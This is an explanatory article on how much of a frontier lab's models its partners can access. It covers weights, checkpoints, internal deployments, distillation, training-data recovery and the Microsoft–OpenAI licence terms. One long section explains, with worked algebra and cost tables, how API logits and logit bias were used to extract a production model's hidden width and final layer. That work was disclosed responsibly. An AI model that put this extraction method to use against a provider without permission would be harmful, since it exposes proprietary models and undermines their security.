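# What commercial partners can see of a frontier AI lab's models: weights, unreleased research and launched products

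## What is a licensee of a frontier model, and what is there to see?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. A licensee is a company with contractual rights to use such a lab's models or other technology. Some licensees can only send questions to a model and read the answers. Others hold a copy of the model, or employ engineers who helped build the machines that trained it. In each deal, it matters whether the partner sees only the lab's launched products or also its unreleased research and its models' inner workings.

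Most of the contracts are secret. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to supply information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. FTC staff anonymised or blacked out much of the detail, so the report often describes what a cloud company did without naming the company.

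OpenAI and Anthropic turned to larger technology companies for money and computing power because frontier models are so expensive to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by the FTC staff, put the cost of models in training in April 2024 at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 and 2026. In return, the larger companies gained a financial stake, a very large cloud customer and, to varying degrees, a view of the technology.

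### The parts of a model

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its outputs. A large model has billions or trillions of them. The architecture is the model's design, which specifies how many layers of calculation there are, what each layer computes and how the results pass from one to the next. Inference code is the software that loads the weights and runs a user's request through them to produce an answer. Anyone with all three and enough suitable chips can run the model without the lab's help. "Model internals" is a wider term for everything behind the outputs, including the code that tunes a model and its internal activity (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).

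Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. In a customer statement in Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software company, says it fine-tuned a Microsoft coding model on its own past corrections to automotive code. It reports that the tuned model got 44% right on the first try in cases where people had needed to rework frontier models' fixes.

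Most customers have no direct access to any of these parts. They use an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends inputs to the provider's servers and receives outputs. The FTC staff call a model "closed" if companies offer it only through products and services of this kind, and "open-weights" if anyone may download it. The flagship models of all five companies were closed when the staff wrote in January 2025.

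### From research idea to product

Researchers developing a new model usually test their ideas about method on small models first, and many of the ideas fail. The failures aren't visible in the finished product, but a rival who knew of them could avoid paying to repeat the experiments. Public evidence that partners see failed experiments is lacking. Their interest in methods is better documented. According to FTC staff, the cloud company in one partnership listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" early on among the things the two sides might share.

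Pretraining, the long first phase of training, needs enormous amounts of data. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which FTC staff equate to roughly 112 million novels. Labs also need data for fine-tuning, and much of it comes from people the lab's contractors pay to rank a model's answers. From the training stage, a partner might want the data, the rules for cleaning and mixing it, and the training code. One cloud company told its partner lab that it would like direct access to the data.

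During training, the lab saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, to protect the run against hardware failure. Someone with the whole series could test each checkpoint and work out which phase of training produced which ability. A company with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining can also fine-tune it in directions that the lab did not choose.

Training produces a final set of weights, but the lab may keep the model to itself. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that labs increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research. They propose that labs disclose these models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, which outsiders cannot otherwise see. The in-house model may also differ from the public one. According to *Internal Deployment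 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), labs configure models differently for internal use, give them privileged access and apply them to high-stakes work.

Before a launch, the lab tests the model for dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour. The results inform its release decision, which is seldom a plain yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. A company that plans to build on the model would want to know the launch date and see the full test results, including the faults the lab could not fix.

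Some models then go to selected organisations in a gated preview, which may come before a general launch or replace it. A contract that covers only internal and launched models leaves out models in preview, because they are no longer purely internal but the lab has not launched them.

A launched product is a model or service that the lab has made generally available to customers. For example, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 through Foundry, its platform for business customers. After launch, anyone with an account can study the outputs. The weights, the checkpoints and the research behind them stay as private as before, unless a contract provides otherwise.

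Real projects are less orderly than this sequence. A lab may use a model in-house while testers are still examining it, and start research on a successor before either has finished.

### Use, possession, inspection and know-how

News reports often say that a partner has "access" to a lab's models, which can mean four separate things. The partner may have a right to use a model, granted by contract. It may have possession of the weights, meaning that they are stored on machines it controls. It may have permission to inspect, meaning that its staff may open the files and examine the weights or code. Or it may have know-how, meaning knowledge of how the lab made the model, which is found largely in people and documents. The table gives a simplified case of each without the other three.

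| Case | Right to use the model | Possession of the weights | Permission to inspect them | Knowledge of how it was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business that sends requests through an API | Yes | No | No | No |
| A data-centre company that stores an encrypted copy for the lab | No | Yes | No | No |
| A security reviewer who examines the weights on the lab's own machines | No | No | Yes | No |
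| A company that has hired some of the lab's former researchers | No | No | No | Yes |

Most real arrangements combine different kinds of access. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have open weights, so anyone may hold, inspect, alter and run them without a partnership. But a download of weights need not include the training data, the training code or the experiments that led to them, so the FTC staff treat openness as a matter of degree. Microsoft overstated what open weights provide when it added the models to its cloud and told developers that "open weights mean full transparency".

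A licence to weights can also restrict where the customer runs them. According to Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, Microsoft now licenses the weights of some of its own models to selected business customers. They can adapt the models but may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft keeps control of the machines.

Know-how is the hardest of the four to pin down in a contract. Aaron Holmes of the technology news site The Information described a video call between senior people at Microsoft and OpenAI in the autumn of 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's in-house AI unit, wanted to know how OpenAI had made its o1 model reason through a question before answering, and was annoyed that OpenAI had not supplied the documentation. Holmes relied on one unnamed person who was present and two Microsoft employees who heard about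 the call afterwards, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, Microsoft, one of the best-placed licensees in the industry, had rights to OpenAI's technology but lacked an explanation of how an important part of it worked.

### Who the partners are

An investor owns part of the lab, or has lent it money that can convert into shares. A host owns the data centres that store and run the model, and may or may not have permission to look at it. A reseller offers the lab's model to its own customers, usually through a cloud platform that carries many models. A product integrator builds the model into another product, such as a word processor or a phone. A joint developer makes something with the lab. For example, Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design arm, on future generations of Amazon's Trainium chips. Joint development tends to require technical detail that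 an investor or a reseller doesn't need.

One company can fill several of these roles, and four pairs of companies matter most here. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and still has a licence to its models and products, as it confirmed in April (Microsoft, 2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and cloud computing, and resells its Claude models (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic and also develops its own rival models, called Gemini. Apple licenses Gemini from Google as a basis for its own AI features.

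Pairings between cloud companies and labs are no longer exclusive. Amazon has said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, builds Claude into its Copilot assistants, and sells it through Foundry. A cloud company may therefore hold confidential information from two labs that compete with each other and with its own model team.

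### Launched products and unreleased research

Press reports are the usual source for where a partner's access ends. Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) cited people familiar with the deal, who said that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's launched products but not to its most secret research. It also reported that Microsoft often saw products long before the public did, because the two companies prepared them for the market together. Some Microsoft engineers also needed to know OpenAI's algorithms in detail to build the computers that trained the models.

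This description combines two separate questions: whether the lab has launched the model yet, and whether the partner sees only its outputs or also its weights, code and methods. One company might have the weights of last year's model, for example, while another can only try next month's model through an API. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published for its deal with Microsoft reflect both questions. They count confidential development methods and internal-only models as "research IP", but exclude architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code from that category.

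Labs worry that a partner may become a rival. In November 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertised one of them as reaching 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. The release shows why a lab would care what its licensee can read, though it is not evidence that Microsoft used anything it learned from OpenAI. FTC staff also found an internal company document that described the risk of cloud partners "cloning" a lab's research.

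Partners worry about depending on the lab. According to FTC staff, one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly in November 2023 that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared overnight, citing its rights to the technology as well as its people, computing power and data. A licence to use a finished model would not have been enough by itself, because improving the model takes know-how.

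Sharing models with partners and keeping them secret both carry risks for the public. Each additional company that holds a model's weights is another place from which someone could steal them, and a cloud company that learns its partner's methods gains an advantage over rivals that have no such partner. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into the models that labs run internally, and according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers such use. A partner that looks at unreleased work for commercial reasons may be one of the few outsiders who know what a lab has built.

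## What can be learned at each level of access?

A partner's possible access ranges from text outputs at the lowest level to the lab's research documents and staff at the highest. The order is approximate, since a partner can have know-how without weights. The table shows what a technically capable partner could do at each level if it used everything it had access to, though a contract may forbid much of that.

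| Access | What a capable partner could do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Test the model's abilities; train another model on its answers | Size, weights and training methods |
| Output probabilities | Imitate the model more efficiently; measure its width; notice some unannounced updates | Nearly all of the weights |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Change the model's behaviour on chosen tasks | The weights, before and after the change |
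| Weights run inside a sealed system | Control the machines; estimate the model's size | The values of the weights |
| Weights open to inspection | Copy, alter and study the model | Most of the training data, the training recipe and the failed experiments |
| Weights with code | Run and adapt the model as the lab does | The same, unless the code includes the training code |
| Research documents and staff | Train a successor and skip the lab's mistakes | Whatever nobody recorded or remembers |

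### Text outputs

A company with access only to a model's text output can give the model thousands of tasks, score the answers and find out where it is strong or weak. The company can also train its own model on the answers. It can't see how many parameters the lab's model has or how the lab trained it.

Early access to a model does not by itself reveal what the model was trained on. A Microsoft team tested an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, and described the results in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023). The researchers wrote prompts and judged the responses. They said they lacked full details of the training data, so they had to assume that GPT-4 might already have seen any existing benchmark. Other people at Microsoft may have known more.

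### Output probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it reduces the preceding text to a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector x, and multiplies this by a matrix W. The matrix has h columns and V rows, one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. The product, z = Wx, is a list of scores called logits, one for each token, which the model converts into probabilities.

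The number h is the model's hidden width. Labs tend to keep it secret because wider models usually have more parameters in total. h is much smaller than V. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, h is 4,096 and V is 32,000.

This difference in size allows an outsider to work out h from the logits. Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt A, where x = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt B, where x = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt C, where x = (2, −1) |
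|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| car | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| bus | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The outsider sees only the three columns of logits. In every row, the logit for C equals the logit for A minus the logit for B, so prompt C adds no new information. A fourth prompt wouldn't either, because any pair of numbers is some combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2), and multiplying by W preserves the combination. The number of independent columns, called the rank, stays at two no matter how many more prompts the outsider tries.

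The same holds for a full-size model. Stacking the logits from n prompts gives a matrix Z = WX, where X holds the n hidden vectors, and the rank of Z cannot exceed h. With more than h varied prompts, the rank normally equals h. Rounding errors can raise the computed rank above h, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which sorts the independent directions in a matrix by size, and look for a sharp drop in size after the h-th direction.

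The logits also reveal W itself, though only up to a change of coordinates. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector x would leave the logits unchanged. So would replacing W with WG and x with G⁻¹x, for any invertible h-by-h matrix G.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this algebra to commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The team used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the token that was normally most likely, and then subtracted the bias. They could repeat this to collect as many logits as they needed. The logits of slightly more than h tokens were enough to find the width.

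They first checked the method on six open models. In five cases it came within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small it returned 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then turned to five OpenAI models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
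| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the team not to publish the last two. The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million parameters (32,000 × 4,096), just under 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

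The team told the affected companies in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited queries that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

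Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters. But a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more, so even an exact width gives only a rough idea of size.

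The same approach can help show how a provider has updated a model. If the model's logits change but still fit the old W, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If they no longer fit, the final layer has changed, as it would after full fine-tuning. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) also describes an attack that uses log-probabilities to expose hidden prompts.

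Later work has mostly shown the method's limits. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Finding that ellipsoid would determine W except for a rotation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the queries needed would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they would cost over $16 million, and by a rough extrapolation the calculation would then take thousands of years.

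Withholding the probabilities only partly protects a model. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that rankings alone reveal the model's width and an approximate final layer, if the provider lists the whole vocabulary from most to least likely. In the paper's tests on two open models, limiting the list to a number of tokens equal to the model's width was enough to protect the layer.

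Outputs reveal little about deeper layers partly because they may not depend on every parameter there. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model of width 64 in which 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one inner matrix could change without affecting any output. No number of queries could recover those parameters. The toy model's inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions, however, so the share of such parameters in a real model could be quite different.

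Few customers could try any of this on a current reasoning model. In July 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported by the reasoning models on its cloud. A later post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message with the same restriction on log-probabilities. These limits apply to partners that depend on an API, while a partner that runs readable weights on its own machines can see every logit.

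### Fine-tuning through an interface

Some labs let customers train a model further without giving them its weights. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer uploads a set of prompts and a grader, which gives each answer a numerical score. OpenAI's system generates several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can pick one of the checkpoints saved during training and use it through the ordinary API.

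A customer who fine-tunes a model changes its weights without seeing them. The customer learns how readily the model improves at a task and roughly how many examples that takes, and might also learn something about the lab's methods. Carlini and colleagues suggest that someone who had recovered the final layer could check whether fine-tuning changed it, and so infer details of how the service works.

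OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning to ordinary customers. According to its *Deprecations* page, the platform stopped accepting new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026. A large partner may be able to negotiate fine-tuning rights that the public platform does not offer.

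### Weights inside a sealed system

In a sealed system, the model runs on the partner's machines, but encryption and restricted controls are meant to stop the partner's staff from reading the weights. The partner still controls the power, the network and the building. It can also see how much storage the model takes up, which gives a clue to its size.

Encrypting a file hardly changes its size, so a host that found 2.4 terabytes of encrypted weights could guess that the model had 1.2 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 2.4 trillion at one. Both are plausible, since companies often store the weights of large production models in 8 bits (one byte) or even 4 bits each.

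A host that watched the machines closely might learn more. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wei and others, in which an attacker on the same server as a model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. Those sizes reveal much of the model's design but none of its trained weights.

### Readable weights, with and without code

A partner that can read the files can easily copy them. The two-byte version, at 2.4 terabytes, fits on a single 4-terabyte consumer drive. Sending it over a fully used 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 32 minutes, and the one-byte version takes 16. Running the copy takes more equipment, which would be a serious expense for an individual but a trivial one for a cloud company. The two-byte version needs at least 13 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and the one-byte version needs at least 7, not counting the memory that each conversation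 uses.

The partner can also learn much of the architecture from the files. The matrix dimensions give the hidden width, the vocabulary size and usually the number of layers, so the partner doesn't need the algebra above. It can fine-tune the model in any way, including ways the lab would not allow through an interface. It can also remove parts of the network and see which abilities suffer.

To run the model without the lab's code, the partner's engineers have to write their own and work out the steps of the calculation that the matrices do not show, such as how the model keeps track of word order. This is routine for a conventional design but could take a lot of trial and error for an unusual one.

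Inference code shows how the model runs, so the partner doesn't have to guess. It also contains the lab's techniques for serving the model quickly and cheaply, which the partner could apply to its own models. Fine-tuning code reveals more, because it shows how the lab adapts a model after pretraining. Neither necessarily includes the code that prepared the data or ran the original training.

### How distillation works

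Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text, output probabilities or internal activity. In each case, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how much the student differs from the teacher.

With text, the training data contain only the token y that the teacher chose at each point. If the student gave that token the probability q(y), the loss is

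L(text) = −log q(y).

With probabilities, the student can match the teacher across the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives each token v the probability p(v), the loss is

L(probabilities) = −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over all tokens v.

Suppose the teacher continues "She felt" with "happy" 60% of the time, "glad" 30% and "sad" 10%, while the student's probabilities are 40%, 20% and 40%. The loss is then 1.12, using natural logarithms. It reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. From a single text sample, the partner would learn only that the teacher had written, say, "happy". The partner would have to repeat the prompt many times to estimate the teacher's probabilities.

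With internal activity, the student also imitates the intermediate steps. A common loss is the squared distance between the two hidden vectors,

L(activity) = ‖t − As‖²,

where t is the teacher's vector, s is the student's, and A is a matrix, learned during training, that converts one width to the other. This requires a view inside the running model, which an API does not give.

A student model can get far more data from another model's probabilities or hidden vectors than from its text. In LLaMA 7B, for example, each token comes from a vocabulary of 32,000 and carries at most about 15 bits. The 32,000 probabilities are computed from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, which comes to about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The hidden vectors from all 32 layers come to about 2.1 million bits. These are upper limits, and much of the data is redundant or useless to the student. Partial lists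 of logits fall between the text and the full set of probabilities. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the top two logits can hold slightly more information than the generated text, and longer lists can retain more.

Theoretical work suggests that access to probabilities makes a real difference. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied models whose logits approximate a low-rank matrix when arranged in a table of prompts against continuations. They proved that an algorithm can learn such a model efficiently if it can choose prompts and read the logits. Researchers believe that learning from random text samples alone is intractable even for some very simple models of this kind.

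The proof is still far from a practical method for copying a frontier model, because it requires the approximation error to shrink much faster with rank than Golowich and colleagues measured in a one-billion-parameter model. When they ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model trained on children's stories, the copy produced readable but clumsy sentences.

A model's text output can pass much of its ability to another model. In its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese lab DeepSeek describes fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without R1's examples.

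That result does not mean that any partner could copy nine-tenths of a model from its answers, because the student was already a capable model before distillation and a mathematics competition tests a narrow skill. DeepSeek also had R1's full written reasoning, since R1 was its own model. OpenAI's customers get less than that. According to Microsoft's documentation, they could get at most a summary of the reasoning for o3 and o4-mini, and access to the summary was restricted.

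A partner with readable weights and working code can use all three methods at once, and its only cost per query is running the machines. The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Apple can make smaller models from Gemini in its own data centres.

### Why weights do not show how the lab made them

Training adds to or subtracts from the same weights in a very large number of small steps. The final file contains only the totals, so it does not show which document caused which change or in what order the documents came.

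The weights file is also too small to hold the training data. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text at about four characters per token. The 70-billion-parameter version takes up 0.14 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 400 times less. A model can memorise some passages word for word, but most of its training text has only a faint influence on its predictions.

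The weights do not contain much of the training recipe. They include no list of the documents the lab filtered out, no training schedule and no instructions to the people who ranked answers. Failed experiments produced other sets of weights, which the lab may have deleted.

Researchers can nevertheless recover something about the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then picked out public web documents that would shift the weights in the same direction if used for training. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the chosen documents reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with random documents and 88% for their expert benchmark.

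The method in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* finds useful substitutes for the training data, though these may not include any of the original documents. The substitutes could be almost as valuable to a competitor as the data itself. The method also makes intermediate checkpoints more sensitive, because a partner with the weights from both the end of pretraining and the finished model would have the pair that the method needs. The paper does not show that the method would work on a frontier model, whose later training involves far more data and several techniques.

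Another approach estimates what share of the training data came from each subject area. *WARP* (2026) reports average errors of 4.6 percentage points per area for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, both tiny models by present standards. Knowing these shares would save a competitor some experiments, but the competitor would still have to find and clean the documents.

A partner could also check whether the lab had trained on a particular text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test that uses reinforcement learning to get a model to reconstruct candidate text, instead of only measuring how well the model predicts it. The test beat passive methods at every stage of training, which suggests that weights hold more information about their training data than earlier work had shown. It could help a partner that already suspects the lab of training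 on a certain book or benchmark, but it would not produce a list of everything the lab used.

These techniques are improving, so a lab that shares weights today cannot be sure how much others will be able to learn from them in a few years. So far, the techniques yield approximations of the data and almost nothing about why the lab made its decisions.

### Research documents and staff

The reasons for the lab's design choices are in its experiment logs, internal papers and training code, and in what its staff remember. A partner that could read the logs would know which ideas had failed and at what scale. If it also had the data specifications and training code, it could start training a successor model.

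Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as which steps in a procedure matter and which are just habit. Microsoft wanted this kind of explanation of o1, if Holmes's account is accurate.

A company needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use know-how, which goes out of date as methods change, while a copied set of weights keeps working. But know-how is harder to take back, because a partner can delete a file at the end of a contract, but its engineers will remember what they have read.

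## How does the Microsoft–OpenAI contract draw the line?

Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their contract several times since 2019. The early versions gave Microsoft rights only to technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The October 2025 version also separated OpenAI's models from the confidential methods behind them and gave Microsoft rights to each for a different length of time. The companies amended the contract again in April 2026, but their announcement doesn't make clear whether Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's research.

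Much of the public record comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping. The trial made public the 2019 contract, emails and text messages about later deals, and testimony from Satya Nadella. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so its verdict did not settle what the licence terms mean. The main sources for the terms since 2025 are the two companies' short announcements summarising a longer agreement.

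| Version | What Microsoft could use | Exclusive? | For how long | Known exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Some of OpenAI's technology, for commercial use | Microsoft was the "preferred partner" | Until AGI | Anything from AGI onwards |
| September 2020 | GPT-3, including a copy of the model | Yes, but OpenAI could still sell access | Not public | Not public |
| January 2023 | OpenAI's technology and know-how | Yes, but OpenAI could still sell its own products | Through 2030, or until AGI | Anything from AGI onwards |
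| October 2025 | Models, products, research and data-centre technology | Until AGI | Models and products through 2032; research until verified AGI or through 2030 | Consumer hardware |
| April 2026 | Models and products; the announcement does not mention research | No | Through 2032 | Not restated |

### The first licence and the copy of GPT-3

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, Microsoft received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents.

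OpenAI described the licence more narrowly at the time. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The word "some" left OpenAI room to hold technology back. According to VentureBeat, the companies also planned to develop new AI technologies for Azure together, so Microsoft was a joint developer as well as a customer from the start.

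The investment also gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI as a company. GeekWire cites an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, under which "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure needed approval from investors who had put in most of the money. Microsoft had put in 85%, so it had an effective veto. But a veto over a merger does not give access to a model's weights, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. According to Redmond Channel Partner's (2026) summary, Nadella testified at the trial that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control.

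In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Elon Musk complained publicly that this was the opposite of open. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a text message that later became a trial exhibit: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). He added that OpenAI could still release its work itself and would keep selling access to GPT-3 through its API.

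The message is the clearest public evidence that Microsoft has held the weights of an OpenAI model since 2020. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The message does not show whether Microsoft also received the training code or data.

Microsoft's licence was "exclusive" in that it shut out other companies. OpenAI kept the right to sell its own models, although an exclusive licence can shut out even the owner of the technology. Nadella described the later deals in the same way at the trial.

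### The expansion of 2021 and 2023

Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, and did not disclose the deal until January 2023. Little is public about how it changed the licence. But in an email to Microsoft during the negotiations, quoted by GeekWire, Altman said OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" to make Microsoft commercially successful.

Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 was much larger. The court record shows that Microsoft wanted it to keep the company from becoming IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, as Nadella had put it to colleagues in April 2022. IBM had put Microsoft's software on its early personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

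Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. By choosing OpenAI, Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", he said, as GeekWire reported from the courtroom audio. He therefore wanted access to the intellectual property that came out of the partnership, while Microsoft kept building its own knowledge.

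Through its investments in 2019, 2021 and 2023, Microsoft obtained OpenAI's "know-how" and an exclusive licence to use the technology and sell products based on it, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news outlet that covered the trial. The outlet reported that Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and that in future it is entitled to one embedded employee for every ten people at OpenAI, or 300 if OpenAI had a staff of 3,000.

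Microsoft engineers embedded at OpenAI could pick up know-how that isn't recorded in any file. Public accounts do not show how many people Microsoft has placed there, what they are allowed to see, or whether the right to place them survived later revisions of the contract.

At this stage the licence still did not extend to AGI, and Microsoft said in January 2025 that the contract ran through 2030.

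Nadella described these rights in much stronger terms in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to The American Bazaar, he told a magazine, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," and added that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial he said he had been trying to assure customers that they could count on Microsoft.

"All the IP rights" overstated the contract, which at the time gave Microsoft no rights to AGI or anything developed after it. "All the capability" is also hard to reconcile with Holmes's account of the 2024 call, in which Microsoft was still asking how OpenAI had built o1.

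### The October 2025 wording, clause by clause

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the change required Microsoft's approval. This put Microsoft in a strong position to negotiate, and it received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and a rewritten licence.

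The companies announced the terms in a blog post on October 28, and Microsoft (2025) furnished the announcement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as an exhibit to a report to investors. The announcement is therefore an official statement, but its bullet points may leave out definitions and exceptions that the contract contains.

Microsoft's rights to "both models and products" now run through 2032. They include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", though the announcement does not explain this condition. This was a large gain for Microsoft, because AGI would no longer end its access to OpenAI's newest models.

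Research, which OpenAI defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", has separate terms. Microsoft keeps its rights to these methods until the expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. Its rights to models last through 2032, whether or not the panel verifies AGI.

Research IP includes, for example, "models intended for internal deployment or research only". It does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, or any IP related to data-centre hardware and software, and Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

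The list therefore protects Microsoft. Because the companies excluded weights from the research category, the earlier deadline for research doesn't apply to them. Microsoft keeps its rights to a launched model's weights for as long as it has rights to the model, through 2032.

Suppose a lease with the same structure provides that a tenant may use the garden until June, that the garden "does not include" the garage, and that the tenant keeps the garage. Nobody would conclude that the tenant had lost the garage or had to leave it in June.

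According to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, a news story from October 2025, Microsoft holds rights to weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code only until the panel confirms AGI or through 2030, and the same deadline applies to the research methods. If that were right, the companies would have had no reason to separate the two categories.

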